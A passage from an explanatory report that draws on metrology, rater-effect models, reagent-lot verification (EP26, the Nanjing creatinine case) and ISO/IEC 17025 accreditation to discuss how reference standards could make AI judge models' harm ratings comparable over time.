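| 6 | A manufacturer's own reference material | No |

A protocol of the fifth kind makes tests agree without establishing that any of them is correct. An international body chooses a set of samples and assigns them values in arbitrary units. Each manufacturer derives a formula that adjusts its test to match those values, and includes the formula's uncertainty in its results.

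The sixth kind of reference is internal to one manufacturer, which might collect samples from patients, give them arbitrary values, and calibrate everything it sells against them. The manufacturer must still document the raw materials and the measurand, state what else could influence the readings, and write instructions for assigning values to the next batch of reference samples. Manufacturers often keep part of the first batch for this purpose. A patient's result can then be comparable with one from the same manufacturer's test five years earlier, though not with a competitor's. The developer whose harm rate went from 6% to 9% with a new grader didn't have even this kind of reference.

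### Counting harmful answers

That harm rate is a count, and metrologists disagree about what a count can be traceable to. The official SI brochure allows formal traceability to the SI through validated procedures, and Theodorsson applies this to counts of cells and gene copies. Possolo and colleagues reject it. In their view, tracing a count of 63 to the number 1 is as trivial as saying that 63 × 1 = 63. Both sides require a full description of what the laboratory is counting, which makes the dispute less important.

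Neutrophils, the white blood cells in the earlier example, vary too much for one perfect specimen to serve as the standard. Possolo and colleagues suggest using a diverse collection of images and a description of identifying features, such as a nucleus with several lobes. Zoologists can similarly designate extra specimens for a species, so that the brown female mallard and the green-headed male both count as mallards.

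Harmful answers vary far more than neutrophils, so a comparable collection would need to include a plain recipe for a poison, a refusal that still gives the crucial step, a short story containing working instructions, and friendly encouragement of an eating disorder. It would also need harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, such as a safety warning that names the same chemicals as the recipe.

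The technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white cells can report 63, give or take 8, because the random variation in such a count is roughly its square root. By the same rule, 60 harmful answers among 1,000 have an uncertainty of about 8, so the developer could report 6%, give or take 0.8 percentage points. This margin covers chance in which questions were included in the test, but it doesn't explain the jump to 9%, because both graders marked the same 1,000 answers.

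Individual labels can have uncertainties too. A geneticist might state that a particular DNA base is adenine with 93% probability. When NIST identified the species in a ginkgo material, it used a verbal scale from "ambiguous" to "most confident", and it certifies an identity only at the top level. An evaluator could likewise admit only undisputed answers to a reference set, but the set would then be easy and would leave out the doubtful answers, on which two graders are most likely to differ.

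Possolo and colleagues hold that a classification can be traceable to a reference that "is recognized and accepted by the relevant community", though never to the SI. Botanists are the relevant community for classifying ginkgo. It isn't clear who the community would be for classifying AI behaviour as "harmful", or whether harm can be defined independently of whoever grades it.

### How anyone could trust the first thermometer

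Physics once had a similar problem. An eighteenth-century experimenter who wanted to check whether the mercury in a glass tube rises evenly with temperature needed to know the true temperatures, which required a thermometer already known to be right. The choice of liquid mattered because mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ by several degrees in between.

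Philosophers call this the problem of coordination. In *Scientific Representation* (2008), Bas van Fraassen describes it as two questions that cannot be answered independently of each other: what counts as measuring temperature, and what temperature is.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists developed reliable thermometers without already having one to check them against. They started from the bodily sense of hot and cold and built crude instruments that mostly agreed with it. The instruments were more consistent than the sense, so people began to use them to correct it. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed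 at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he preferred air. His comparisons ruled out some thermometers as inconsistent, though they didn't prove that air thermometers were right. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each generation of scientists uses an imperfect standard to build a better one.

Eran Tal, a philosopher who has studied how metrologists standardise time, gives models a larger role. Because nobody has a perfect second to compare an atomic clock with, metrologists model the effects that disturb each clock, correct for them, and check whether the corrected clocks agree.

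In AI evaluation, human judgement could serve as the first rough standard, as bodily sensation did for temperature, and a grader built on it might later reveal the raters' errors. Regnault's test is riskier to apply to judge models. He chose how his thermometers differed, whereas judge models may share much of their training data and therefore many of their errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. Physicists could also use well-tested laws to relate temperature to pressure and other quantities, but no such laws exist for harm.

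### Expert labels and the people behind them

Four candidate references are already in use in some form. The ratings below are rough, and "independence" means independence from the grader under test.

| Candidate | Stability | Independence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples labelled by experts | The labels stay fixed, but new experts may judge differently | High, if the experts see no machine scores | High |
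| Outcomes checked by code or proof | High | High | High for maths and programming, low for most harms |
| A written rubric with worked cases | The text stays fixed, but readers interpret it differently | Medium, because someone or something must apply it | High, if the cases are well chosen |
| Frozen model outputs | Perfect for the text itself | None, if an older grader supplied the scores | Falls as models change |

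Expert labels are the most natural reference standard, and researchers often call them "gold" or "ground truth". Hardy points out in *All that Glitters* that these labels also contain errors. In Hardy's data on classroom teaching, even the experts' ratings were very unreliable, and standard metrics could hide both how poor the labels were and how well the models performed.

How well people agree depends a lot on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a response broke one specific rule, and pairs of them reached a Cohen's kappa between 0.63 and 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task was harder in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), where one rater chose between several labels for a model's behaviour and matched the automated label on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%). The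 reported kappa of 0.56 implies that chance alone would have produced about 28% agreement. With a single rater, nobody can tell how many of the 33 mismatches were the rater's mistakes.

Agreement among human judges also varies by subject, which a single agreement figure for a whole dataset would hide. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) used conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When three people judged the intent behind a conversation, they were not unanimous on 4.3% of conversations about harassment and 30.1% of those about non-violent crime.

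Raters also differ systematically, which matters more for a reference than random errors do. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed data from OpenAI in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. When two raters scored the same summary, weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low figures partly to the many top scores, which raise the agreement expected by chance.

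They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing that separates the quality of a piece of work from the habits of the person marking it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a summary gets score k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the summary's quality, δ is how demanding the criterion is, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is that rater's own threshold for giving score k. Suppose a typical rater has odds of 2 to 1 of giving a summary a 6 rather than a 5. For a rater one unit more severe, the odds are 2 × e⁻¹, or about 0.74 to 1. If the score must be either 5 or 6, the same summary's chance of getting a 6 drops from 67% to 42%.

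The model needs raters whose work overlaps. If one group marks summaries that nobody else sees, it is hard to tell whether those raters are harsh or the summaries are bad.

T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries that people had written. One of the two had received many of its scores from severe raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each system because a version that included all the systems couldn't be estimated, so the new ranking depends on the separate scales being comparable. Still, an evaluator who ranks systems by raw human scores may partly be ranking them by which raters they happened to get.

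Most of the evidence on how raters change over time comes from education. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists rater drift among the well-documented effects in essay marking, along with severity, a preference for the middle of the scale, and the halo effect, in which one good quality raises a rater's scores for the others. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, extend the Rasch approach to changes within a single round of marking. In their model, a rater's ability to tell good work from bad can rise with practice or fall with fatigue, and each score can depend on whoever the rater assessed just before. A frozen set of labels doesn't drift, but it still reflects the state its raters were in when they labelled it. If a new panel extends the set three years later, the two panels need to label some of the same items, much as laboratories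 measure a new batch of a WHO reference standard against the old one.

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates lapses of attention from real differences in interpretation, and both from forced choice, where a rater finds two labels reasonable but may give only one. A reference set should therefore keep the individual votes. Votes of six to four and ten to zero can both produce the label "toxic", and a single plurality label hides the difference, as Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out. But collecting more votes per item costs money, so a fixed budget covers fewer items.

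Averaging several raters can give a better reference than any one of them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge model's scores correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.58 for image generation but only 0.16 for inventing acronyms. A judge can correlate more strongly with an average of raters than the raters do with each other, so the study sets too low a limit when it treats agreement among humans as the practical ceiling for a judge. For example, if the raters' scores correlate with each other at r = 0.3 and their errors are independent, a judge that perfectly tracked the quality they all respond to would correlate with the average of three raters at √(3r / (1 + 2r)), which is 0.75.

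This works only if the raters respond to the same quality. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes three examiners who marked answers to Thailand's bar exam. On 3 of the 15 items, one examiner gave very low marks and the other two didn't. No judge model consistently sided with the low marker. That examiner may be an outlier, but the low marks may also reflect a stricter reading of the law that the models have never learned. Averaging the three marks on those items would produce a mark that none of the examiners would endorse.

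The labels also have to be independent of the grader they are used to check. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who correct a grader's scores tend to stay close to them, especially under time pressure. If the developer then uses the corrected scores to check the grader, the grader will look better than it is. Having people label before they see the grader's scores avoids this, but it is slow.

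The best model for a label set is probably one that accounts for rater severity from the start, as the Measuring Hate Speech corpus does by using Rasch methods to build its scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed language models on that scale and found that they differed systematically from human raters in severity, in their use of the rating scale, and in their sensitivity to which group a comment targeted. Ordinary agreement scores would have hidden most of these differences.

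### Code, rubrics and frozen outputs

Most of these problems disappear when a program can check a task's outcome. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a test suite will run the same way next year if the software versions stay the same. Such a reference can be stricter than any panel. But tests can miss bugs, and a proof checker only establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement captures the original question.

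Code can check for only a narrow range of harms. A log can show whether an AI agent deleted a file without permission, but no program can check whether an answer would push a distressed reader towards self-harm. The HbA1c story suggests that evaluators should keep the well-defined quantity as a reference and study how it relates to the one people care about, instead of counting only what code can check. This requires cases in which both have been measured, and the relation may be much looser than the straight line between the two HbA1c scales.

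A written rubric with worked cases resembles the reference procedure for an enzyme. It can be very detailed, and anyone can obtain an exact copy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, three language models from different companies were given the same detailed definitions and failed to agree unanimously on 84 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 301 for three people. The gap was small for harassment, at 38 for the models and 43 for the people. The models' consistency is useful, but they may all misread the definitions in the same way.

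Rubrics don't always make models agree, either. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. People don't always read a rule as its writers meant it. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each response with the relevant rule in front of them, and their majority label matched the dataset's 82.7% of the time. A rubric's writer can't specify the reader the way a laboratory can specify an enzyme test, down to the temperature. Worked cases help by showing where a rule's boundary lies. An evaluator who revises the rubric needs to relabel them, because the revision may have changed the measurand.

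Frozen model outputs are the closest thing in AI to the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram, with the advantage that a stored file can stay identical to the last character. The diabetes trial and its follow-up study similarly used frozen blood samples to keep HbA1c results consistent over 20 years. The value of frozen outputs as a standard depends on where their reference scores come from. If last year's judge model supplied them, the traceability chain ends at that judge, and an evaluator can tell whether a new judge differs from it but not which of them is right. This is a manufacturer's own reference, the sixth kind in the ISO standard, and any developer could set one up this week. Labels from people who never saw the judge's scores would make it a better reference.

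The texts also become less relevant. Testing a grader on short chatbot answers from 2024 shows little about how it will handle a long record of an agent's actions in 2026, just as NIST's first vitamin D serums were little help in checking measurements in pregnant women. The evaluator then has to add new outputs and assign values to them while the old set is still available, and ideally while some of the people who labelled it are too.

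## Reagent-lot verification in clinical laboratories

A hospital laboratory may keep the same blood analyser for years, but it regularly replaces the chemicals the analyser uses up, which manufacturers produce in batches called reagent lots. The same blood can give a different result with a new lot, so a new lot is comparable to a replacement judge model in AI evaluation. Before laboratories use a new lot for patients, they measure some of the same samples with both lots and compare the results, a procedure called reagent-lot verification.

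### Why a new lot can shift results

In a typical test, the analyser mixes a patient's serum, the clear liquid that remains after blood clots, with a reagent that reacts with the substance of interest. The reaction gives off light or changes colour. The analyser measures this signal and converts it to a concentration with a calibration curve, which staff made earlier from samples of known concentration. If a new lot of reagent reacts more strongly than the previous one, the results rise even though the analyser works as before.

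Recalibrating with a new reagent lot corrects its response to the calibration samples, but not necessarily to patients' serum, which also contains fats, proteins and sometimes drugs that may affect the new lot differently from the old one.

According to the American Association for Clinical Chemistry, possible causes of differences between reagent lots include a change in a critical raw material, a less stable reagent, damage during transport or storage, and incorrect calibration. Tests that use antibodies are especially prone to these differences because antibodies vary in purity and in how tightly they bind (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot-to-lot differences*). French guidance by Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues (2021), *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories*, treats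 a new batch as a critical event, like a recalibration or the replacement of a part. It also recommends shipping reagents separately from the samples used to check them, so that heat during one delivery doesn't damage both.

### The EP26 procedure

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a US organisation that writes standards for medical laboratories, publishes a procedure for lot changes called EP26. The first edition, *User Evaluation of Between-Reagent Lot Variation* (2013), is known as EP26-A. It is designed to detect shifts that could affect patients without taking too much of a laboratory's time, since staff have to repeat the work at every lot change. The second edition, *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen and Bachmann, 2022), keeps the emphasis on patient samples. Manufacturers who want to establish how much their lots vary need a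 different guideline, according to CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide*.

Tao and colleagues applied the first edition to 16 tests at a laboratory in Guangzhou. One test measured carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that doctors track in some cancer patients, and its figures illustrate the procedure.

The laboratory first sets a critical difference, the largest difference between lots that it will accept at a given concentration. According to MLO's *QC practices that prevent inaccurate results from reagent lot variances*, this comes from the total allowable error, the largest error a result can have and still be acceptable. In *Sample size and rejection limits for detecting reagent lot variability*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2020) tried three ways of setting the critical difference on 83 chemistry tests. Two were based on how much the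 substance varies naturally in people, and one on the limits of external quality agencies. The number of samples a laboratory needed depended on the method it used.

Tao and colleagues instead calculated the critical difference from the scatter of the test itself. EP26 requires two figures for this scatter anyway. Repeatability is the scatter when staff measure the same sample several times in one run, and for CEA at 3.82 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml) it was 2.44%. Within-lot imprecision also includes variation from day to day while the lot stays the same, and it was 3.61%. From this they got:

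critical difference = 3.09 × 1.41 × 3.61% = 15.7%

The 1.41 is the square root of 2, included because the laboratory compares two results, each with its own scatter. The 3.09 determines how rarely chance alone would produce such a large difference. Tao and colleagues describe it as a one-sided 99% limit, but 3.09 corresponds to 99.9%. The value for 99% is 2.33.

Next, the laboratory chooses the concentrations to test. EP26 asks for samples near medical decision levels, the values at which a doctor might act differently. A case in South Australia shows why. Routine verification there missed that new lots of a test for PSA, a protein made by the prostate, read slightly too high. The error mattered most for men who had had their prostates removed because of cancer. Some went from an undetectable PSA to a low but detectable one, a change that can mean the cancer has returned and could have led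 to needless biopsies.

For CEA, the decision levels were 3.82 and 71.83 ng/ml. Tables in EP26 convert the critical difference and the two scatter figures into a number of samples and a rejection limit. Here they gave three samples near each level and a limit of 0.7 times the critical difference of 15.7%, which is 11.0%, or 0.42 ng/ml at the lower level. The limit has to be below the critical difference because the comparison has random error. If the limit were 15.7%, a lot with a true shift of exactly 15.7% would pass about half the time.

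Tao and colleagues planned for a statistical power of 0.80, meaning an 80% chance of catching a shift as large as the critical difference. Higher power requires more samples or a stricter limit, and a stricter limit rejects more good lots. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* (Serdar, Cihan and colleagues, 2020) describes 0.8 as the usual ideal but adds that such thresholds are generally arbitrary conventions.

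Staff then measure the patient samples with both lots and average the differences at each level. Suppose the three low samples read 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 ng/ml with the old lot and 3.8, 4.1 and 4.2 with the new one. The average difference is 0.23 ng/ml, which is within the limit of 0.42, so the new lot passes at this level. It must also pass at the other level.

If a lot fails, the laboratory can repeat the comparison with more samples in case the failure was due to chance, but it shouldn't widen the limit to fit the data. It can also ask the manufacturer for another lot, temporarily send its samples to another laboratory, or work out a correction factor with the manufacturer. Tao and colleagues note that manufacturers have little motivation to act until other users report the same problem.

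### EP26-A against a laboratory's own rule

Before this study, the Guangzhou laboratory had a simpler rule. Staff measured five patient samples spread over the test's range and accepted the new lot if at least four of them differed by no more than a third of the total allowable error.

EP26-A required between 3 and 12 samples per test. Ten of the 16 tests needed five or fewer, while progesterone needed 12 and two tumour markers needed 11 and 10. The limits were generally looser than the old ones for 11 tests. For progesterone at a low concentration, the limit widened from 0.04 to 0.09 ng/ml.

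Tao and colleagues suspected that part of this looseness came from their own data. For vitamin B12 at the higher level, they had used an overall scatter of 5.62%, which was inflated by differences between lots. Within three individual lots, the scatter was only 5.02%, 4.35% and 3.27%. Using 5.62% gave a critical difference of 24.5%, whereas 4.35% would have given 19.0%. Past shifts between lots had therefore made the laboratory more likely to accept new ones. A critical difference based on what doctors need would avoid this problem.

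They also applied the new limits to old records. In 2019 the laboratory had verified 49 lots with 245 sample comparisons, of which only 62 (25.3%) were near a decision level. The two methods agreed in all 32 paired verifications. This is weak support for either method because every lot passed under both, so the comparison can't show which would better catch a bad lot. Most of the old records also had only one sample near a given level, but EP26-A usually required two or more.

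Kim and colleagues found EP26-A workable for many common tests. One patient sample per decision level was enough in more than half of their 83 tests. In some cases, the procedure gave a sample number or limit that was impractical, and in others its tables had no entry for the power they wanted.

### The creatinine lot that passed its controls

On 16 November 2017, staff at a hospital laboratory in Nanjing noticed that several patients' creatinine results didn't fit their symptoms or earlier results. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level suggests kidney trouble. The test seemed to be working, because that day's quality-control samples had given normal readings.

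Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* that the laboratory had accidentally switched to a new reagent lot and the technician had overlooked the verification. Chen and colleagues then used both lots to measure serum from 20 patients, with concentrations across the test's range. The table shows results for six of these patients and both controls, in micromoles per litre (µmol/L).

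| Sample | Old lot | New lot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 2 | 51.7 | 121.1 | +134.2% |
| Patient 7 | 105.0 | 131.7 | +25.4% |
| Patient 10 | 132.1 | 237.3 | +79.6% |
| Patient 11 | 134.3 | 142.0 | +5.7% |
| Control 1 | 135.0 | 134.6 | −0.3% |
| Patient 15 | 428.3 | 439.3 | +2.6% |
| Control 2 | 449.5 | 445.0 | −1.0% |
| Patient 20 | 887.9 | 892.1 | +0.5% |

The patients' creatinine results were 34% higher on average with the new lot, and 10 of the 20 differed by more than the 12% that a Chinese standard allows. The control results changed by only 0.3% and 1.0%. Concentration alone doesn't explain why the patients' results changed more, because patient 10 and the first control had almost the same creatinine level with the old lot. Patients 10 and 11 also had similar levels, but their results shifted by 80% and 6%, so something else in their serum probably affected the reaction. If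 so, no single correction factor would have fixed the results.

The test uses two reagents, so Chen and colleagues swapped them one at a time. With the old lots of both reagents, the median result for the 20 patients was 133 µmol/L. The median was 134 when they replaced only the second reagent and 157 when they replaced only the first, so the fault was in the first reagent. The control results remained satisfactory in all these combinations.

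The problem also showed in the laboratory's routine patient results. Between 16 October and 15 November, the daily median for all patients stayed between 61 and 70 µmol/L. On 16 November, the median for the 360 patients measured with the new lot was 102 µmol/L. Staff caught the error before issuing any reports and remeasured all 360 samples with the old lot.

The laboratory had the same kind of rule as the one in Guangzhou, which was to measure five patient samples and accept the lot if at least four were within the limit. Chen and colleagues don't calculate how well this rule would have worked, so the following calculation from their data is this report's own. There are 15,504 ways to choose five samples from the 20. All five pass in 252 of them, and exactly four pass in 2,100. If the five were chosen at random, the laboratory would therefore have accepted the bad lot about 15% of the time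 (2,352 out of 15,504).

The choice of concentrations matters much more than this average suggests. The seven highest samples all pass, so a technician who used the five highest would accept the lot. The eight lowest all fail, so if the technician divided the 20 samples into five groups by concentration and took one from each, at least two would fail and the laboratory would always reject the lot. Five well-spread samples would have been enough here, though the shift was unusually large.

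### Commutability

The Nanjing controls failed as a check on the new lot because they lacked commutability, the ability of a reference or control material to behave like real samples under the methods compared. When a laboratory changes lots, the methods compared are the old lot and the new one. If patient samples at some concentration read 10% higher with the new lot, a commutable control at that concentration should also read about 10% higher.

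Control materials often differ from fresh serum because of how manufacturers make them. Manufacturers usually pool serum from several donors, add substances to reach concentrations found in disease, and stabilise the mixture with additives or freeze-drying (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024, *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability*). Tao and colleagues mention that a manufacturer may also have optimised the control it supplies to give correct readings with each new lot.

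Ambade, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, examined how often a new reagent lot shifts control results and patient results differently. Their laboratory in Pune, India, changed lots 60 times in a year, and each time staff measured ten patient samples and two control materials with both the old and new lots. In 10 of the 60 changes (16.7%), the shift in the controls differed significantly from the shift in the patient samples. Earlier studies they cite found such differences in 7.8% and 40.9% of lot changes.

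The 16.7% is a rough figure. With ten patients and two controls, the study's statistical test can give a significant result only if both control shifts lie above all ten patient shifts or both lie below them. Chance would produce this in about 2 of 60 changes, so most of the ten differences are probably real, but the test would also have missed many moderate ones. None of the ten exceeded the laboratory's acceptance limits. Only 4 of the 120 control shifts exceeded two standard deviations, the range the laboratory allowed.

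Controls can also give false alarms, which could lead a laboratory that relies on them to reject a good lot. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology*, a study of blood tests for infections, covers 88 results from controls after lot changes. Of these, 22 (25%) were more than three SD from the previous mean, and the furthest was 7.7 SD away.

While the reagent lot stays the same, laboratories can still use controls to detect a poor calibration, a badly serviced analyser or a slow drift. But controls are a poor basis for deciding whether two lots give patients the same results.

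### Two tests for commutability

To test whether a material is commutable, researchers measure it alongside samples from many individual patients, using at least two methods. Ideally, one is a reference method that other substances in the serum hardly affect. Vierbaum and colleagues report a recommended minimum of 30 patient samples.

One test of commutability uses a prediction interval. Researchers plot each patient's result from the routine method against the result from the reference method and fit a line, usually by Deming regression, which allows for errors in both methods. Around the line they draw a band that should contain about 95% of patient samples. A material that falls inside the band is considered commutable. The test is weak when a method is imprecise, because the band is then so wide that almost any material will fall inside it.

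The other test uses the difference in bias. If a routine method reads patient samples 3% higher than the reference method does, and the material 10% higher, the difference in bias is 7 percentage points. The researchers calculate the uncertainty of this difference and compare the whole interval with a limit they chose beforehand. With a limit of 9 points, the material is commutable if the difference is 7 ± 1 and not commutable if it is 13 ± 2. A difference of 7 ± 4 is inconclusive because the interval crosses the limit.

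Wise and colleagues compared the two tests in their study of NIST's vitamin D serums. They limited the bias from imperfect commutability to 8.8%, based on the accuracy doctors need. Doctors can recognise the effect of vitamin supplements only if a test's uncertainty is below 13.6%. The study allotted three-eighths of this (5.1%) to imperfect commutability and multiplied by √3 to convert that uncertainty into a maximum bias.

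Laboratories then measured the NIST serums and samples from 50 individual donors. They used 17 binding assays, which detect vitamin D with antibodies or other binding molecules, and nine assays based on mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. For the mass spectrometry assays, every serum was commutable according to the prediction interval, but some results based on the difference in bias were inconclusive for five of the nine assays.

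For the binding assays, whether a serum counted as commutable depended heavily on the statistical test and the choice of donors. With all 50 donors, the prediction interval classed nearly every serum as commutable. Eight of the donors had high levels of vitamin D2, a form found in some supplements, which several assays measure poorly. Their scattered results widened the interval. When Wise and colleagues left them out, the interval shrank by up to 60% for some assays, and a NIST serum rich in vitamin D2 now fell outside it for several assays. Under the difference-in-bias test, which was stricter still, the serum from women in the last three months of pregnancy was not commutable for 12 of the 17 assays.

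Yet that serum came from pregnant women, and none of the 50 donors was pregnant. The extra protein in pregnant women's blood probably interfered with the binding assays, so Wise and colleagues attribute the failure to the assays and consider the NIST serums fit for use. A material can fail the test because it resembles patients the researchers left out of the comparison.

Vierbaum and colleagues conclude that commutability depends on the exact study design as well as the material. They doubt that even 30 patients can represent the variety a laboratory sees, particularly people who are very ill or take several drugs. They also note that the two tests can disagree on the same data. A supplier who calls a control commutable should therefore at least state which methods the study covered and what limit it used.

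EP26 avoids much of this difficulty by using patient samples. Staff still have to choose the right patients and store their samples properly, since freezing can change some proteins.

### Small shifts that add up

Even if a laboratory verifies every lot, its results can still become less comparable over the years. Under EP26, the laboratory compares each new lot with the one before it, so small shifts in the same direction can accumulate unnoticed. If the limit is 5% and every lot reads 2% higher than the last, all of them pass, but after ten changes the results are 22% too high. If the shifts are equally likely to go up or down, they partly cancel, and ten of them typically add up to about 6%.

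At the Mayo Clinic, results from a test for IGF-1 (insulin-like growth factor 1), a hormone that doctors measure when they suspect a growth disorder, crept upwards from lot to lot over several years, and the routine comparisons didn't reveal it. More and more patients had results above the normal range without the symptoms to match, and their doctors noticed and told the laboratory. Alicia Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues published the case in 2013. In Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Ravinder Singh, Ph.D., and Alicia Algeciras-Schimnich, Ph.D., Comment on Hormone Measurement* (2018), Algeciras-Schimnich, who chaired the clinic's division of clinical biochemistry and immunology, gives it as an example of inconsistent lots. CLN, a magazine for laboratory professionals, warns that errors of this kind can lead doctors to prescribe unnecessary treatment or the wrong dose.

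The comparisons failed because they had too little power to detect small shifts. Suppose a test has a repeatability of 3%. The difference between two lots on a single sample then has a scatter of 4.2%, and the average difference over five samples has a scatter of 1.9%. If the laboratory accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it will detect a true rise of 2% only about a quarter of the time. The laboratory would need about 28 samples at every lot change to detect that rise 80% of the time.

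Ambade and colleagues looked for cumulative drift in three tests, one for calcium and two for liver enzymes, over five lot changes each, and found none. However, a slow drift like the one in IGF-1 could easily go undetected over only five changes in one year.

One remedy is to stop treating the previous lot as the standard. MLO describes a European approach that divides the acceptable uncertainty into within-lot and between-lot parts, and bases the between-lot part on how much a person's own level naturally varies. A laboratory can then compare each new lot with the average of all earlier lots, so a lot only slightly higher than the previous one can still fail. Laboratories can also pool their comparisons to get more samples than any one of them could collect.

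### Running patient medians

The daily medians that exposed the Nanjing lot can also help detect slow drift. A laboratory that measures hundreds of patients a day has a large set of real samples at no extra cost, and commutability isn't a concern. A computer calculates the median for each day or week and plots it over time. The median works well because a few extremely ill patients hardly affect it. Chen and colleagues recommend this method as a complement to control materials, and Giannoli and colleagues include monitoring patient averages among their measures against drift.

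Plotting the patients' median also avoids a problem with control charts. When a new lot changes the reading of a control, staff often give the control a new target value. In the serology study, 57 of the 88 control results met the criterion for a new target, a shift of more than one SD. Each reset makes the chart look normal again and hides any long-term trend. The patients' median needs no target, so its plot can continue unbroken across many lots.

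Small shifts still take time to detect. In Nanjing, the daily median normally varied between 61 and 70 µmol/L. A 2% rise would have moved it by about 1.3 µmol/L, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation on a single day, though it might show in averages over several weeks. By then the laboratory would have reported thousands of results. Comparing the two lots can catch a large shift before it affects any patient.

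The median also depends on who the patients are. If a hospital opens a kidney clinic, its median creatinine will rise even though the reagent is fine, and some substances vary with the seasons. A change in the median is therefore a reason to investigate. To tell whether the reagent or the patients have changed, staff have to measure the same samples with both lots, which requires having kept some of the old lot.

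## ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and schemes for AI testers

The Nanjing laboratory had a rule for checking new reagent lots, but a technician once overlooked it. Patients can't see a lapse like that, and few could judge whether the rule was adequate. Accreditation is meant to help people who rely on a laboratory but can't inspect it. An authoritative body sends specialists to examine the laboratory's work and formally recognises the laboratory as competent for particular tests. The specialists apply the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 to most testing and calibration laboratories, while medical laboratories have their own standard, ISO 15189. Since October 2026, Singapore has had a scheme with a similar purpose for companies that test AI.

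### Who accredits whom

Most countries have a national accreditation body. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) describes how one works. A laboratory that wants accreditation for weighing gold bars, for example, submits documents about its staff, equipment, calibrations and procedures. Its management system must have been running for at least two months before the council sends a team leader and a technical assessor who knows the field. They interview staff and have them demonstrate the test, measure samples the council supplies, or take part in a comparison with other laboratories.

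The assessors grade shortcomings as minor, significant or critical. A lack of traceability can count as critical, and the council won't accredit a laboratory for a test with a critical shortcoming. The laboratory has a month to submit corrections for lesser shortcomings. A committee then reviews the assessors' report and decides whether to accredit the laboratory. The certificate is valid for four years, and assessors normally return every twelve months.

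Evaluators from other accreditation bodies check the council's own work against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Bodies that pass join an arrangement to accept each other's accreditations, so a buyer in Germany can rely on a gold certificate from Singapore without having the bars weighed again. ILAC ran this arrangement for laboratories until the end of 2025, and the International Accreditation Forum ran a similar one for certification bodies. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both organisations. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) states that existing accreditations remain recognised during the transition. No higher authority oversees the accreditation bodies, so the system depends on their willingness to criticise each other.

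### Competence for a stated scope

The certificate comes with a schedule that lists the tests it covers. The Singapore Accreditation Council calls accreditation "not a blanket approval" for everything a laboratory does. A laboratory accredited to weigh gold bars may also test their purity, but it can't present those results as accredited unless the schedule includes that test.

Accreditation also isn't evidence of the product's quality. An accredited report that a bar weighs 100 g is good evidence of its mass, but the bar could be gold-plated tungsten. Similarly, an accredited laboratory could report that a judge model marked 6% of a chatbot's answers as harmful. Readers could expect that competent people had followed a defined method, but they would still have to decide whether the method measured the right thing and whether 6% is acceptable.

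### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size (ISO, 2017). A company's in-house laboratory can apply for accreditation, but it must identify pressures on its judgement, such as the company's commercial interests, and show how it removes or reduces them. An AI developer's own evaluation team could therefore apply in principle.

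The standard's definition of equipment includes measuring instruments, software, reference data, reagents and anything else that can influence a result. A laboratory must verify equipment before using it and record its identity, including the software version. The laboratory must calibrate measuring equipment if its accuracy affects the validity of the results, or if calibration is needed to establish traceability.

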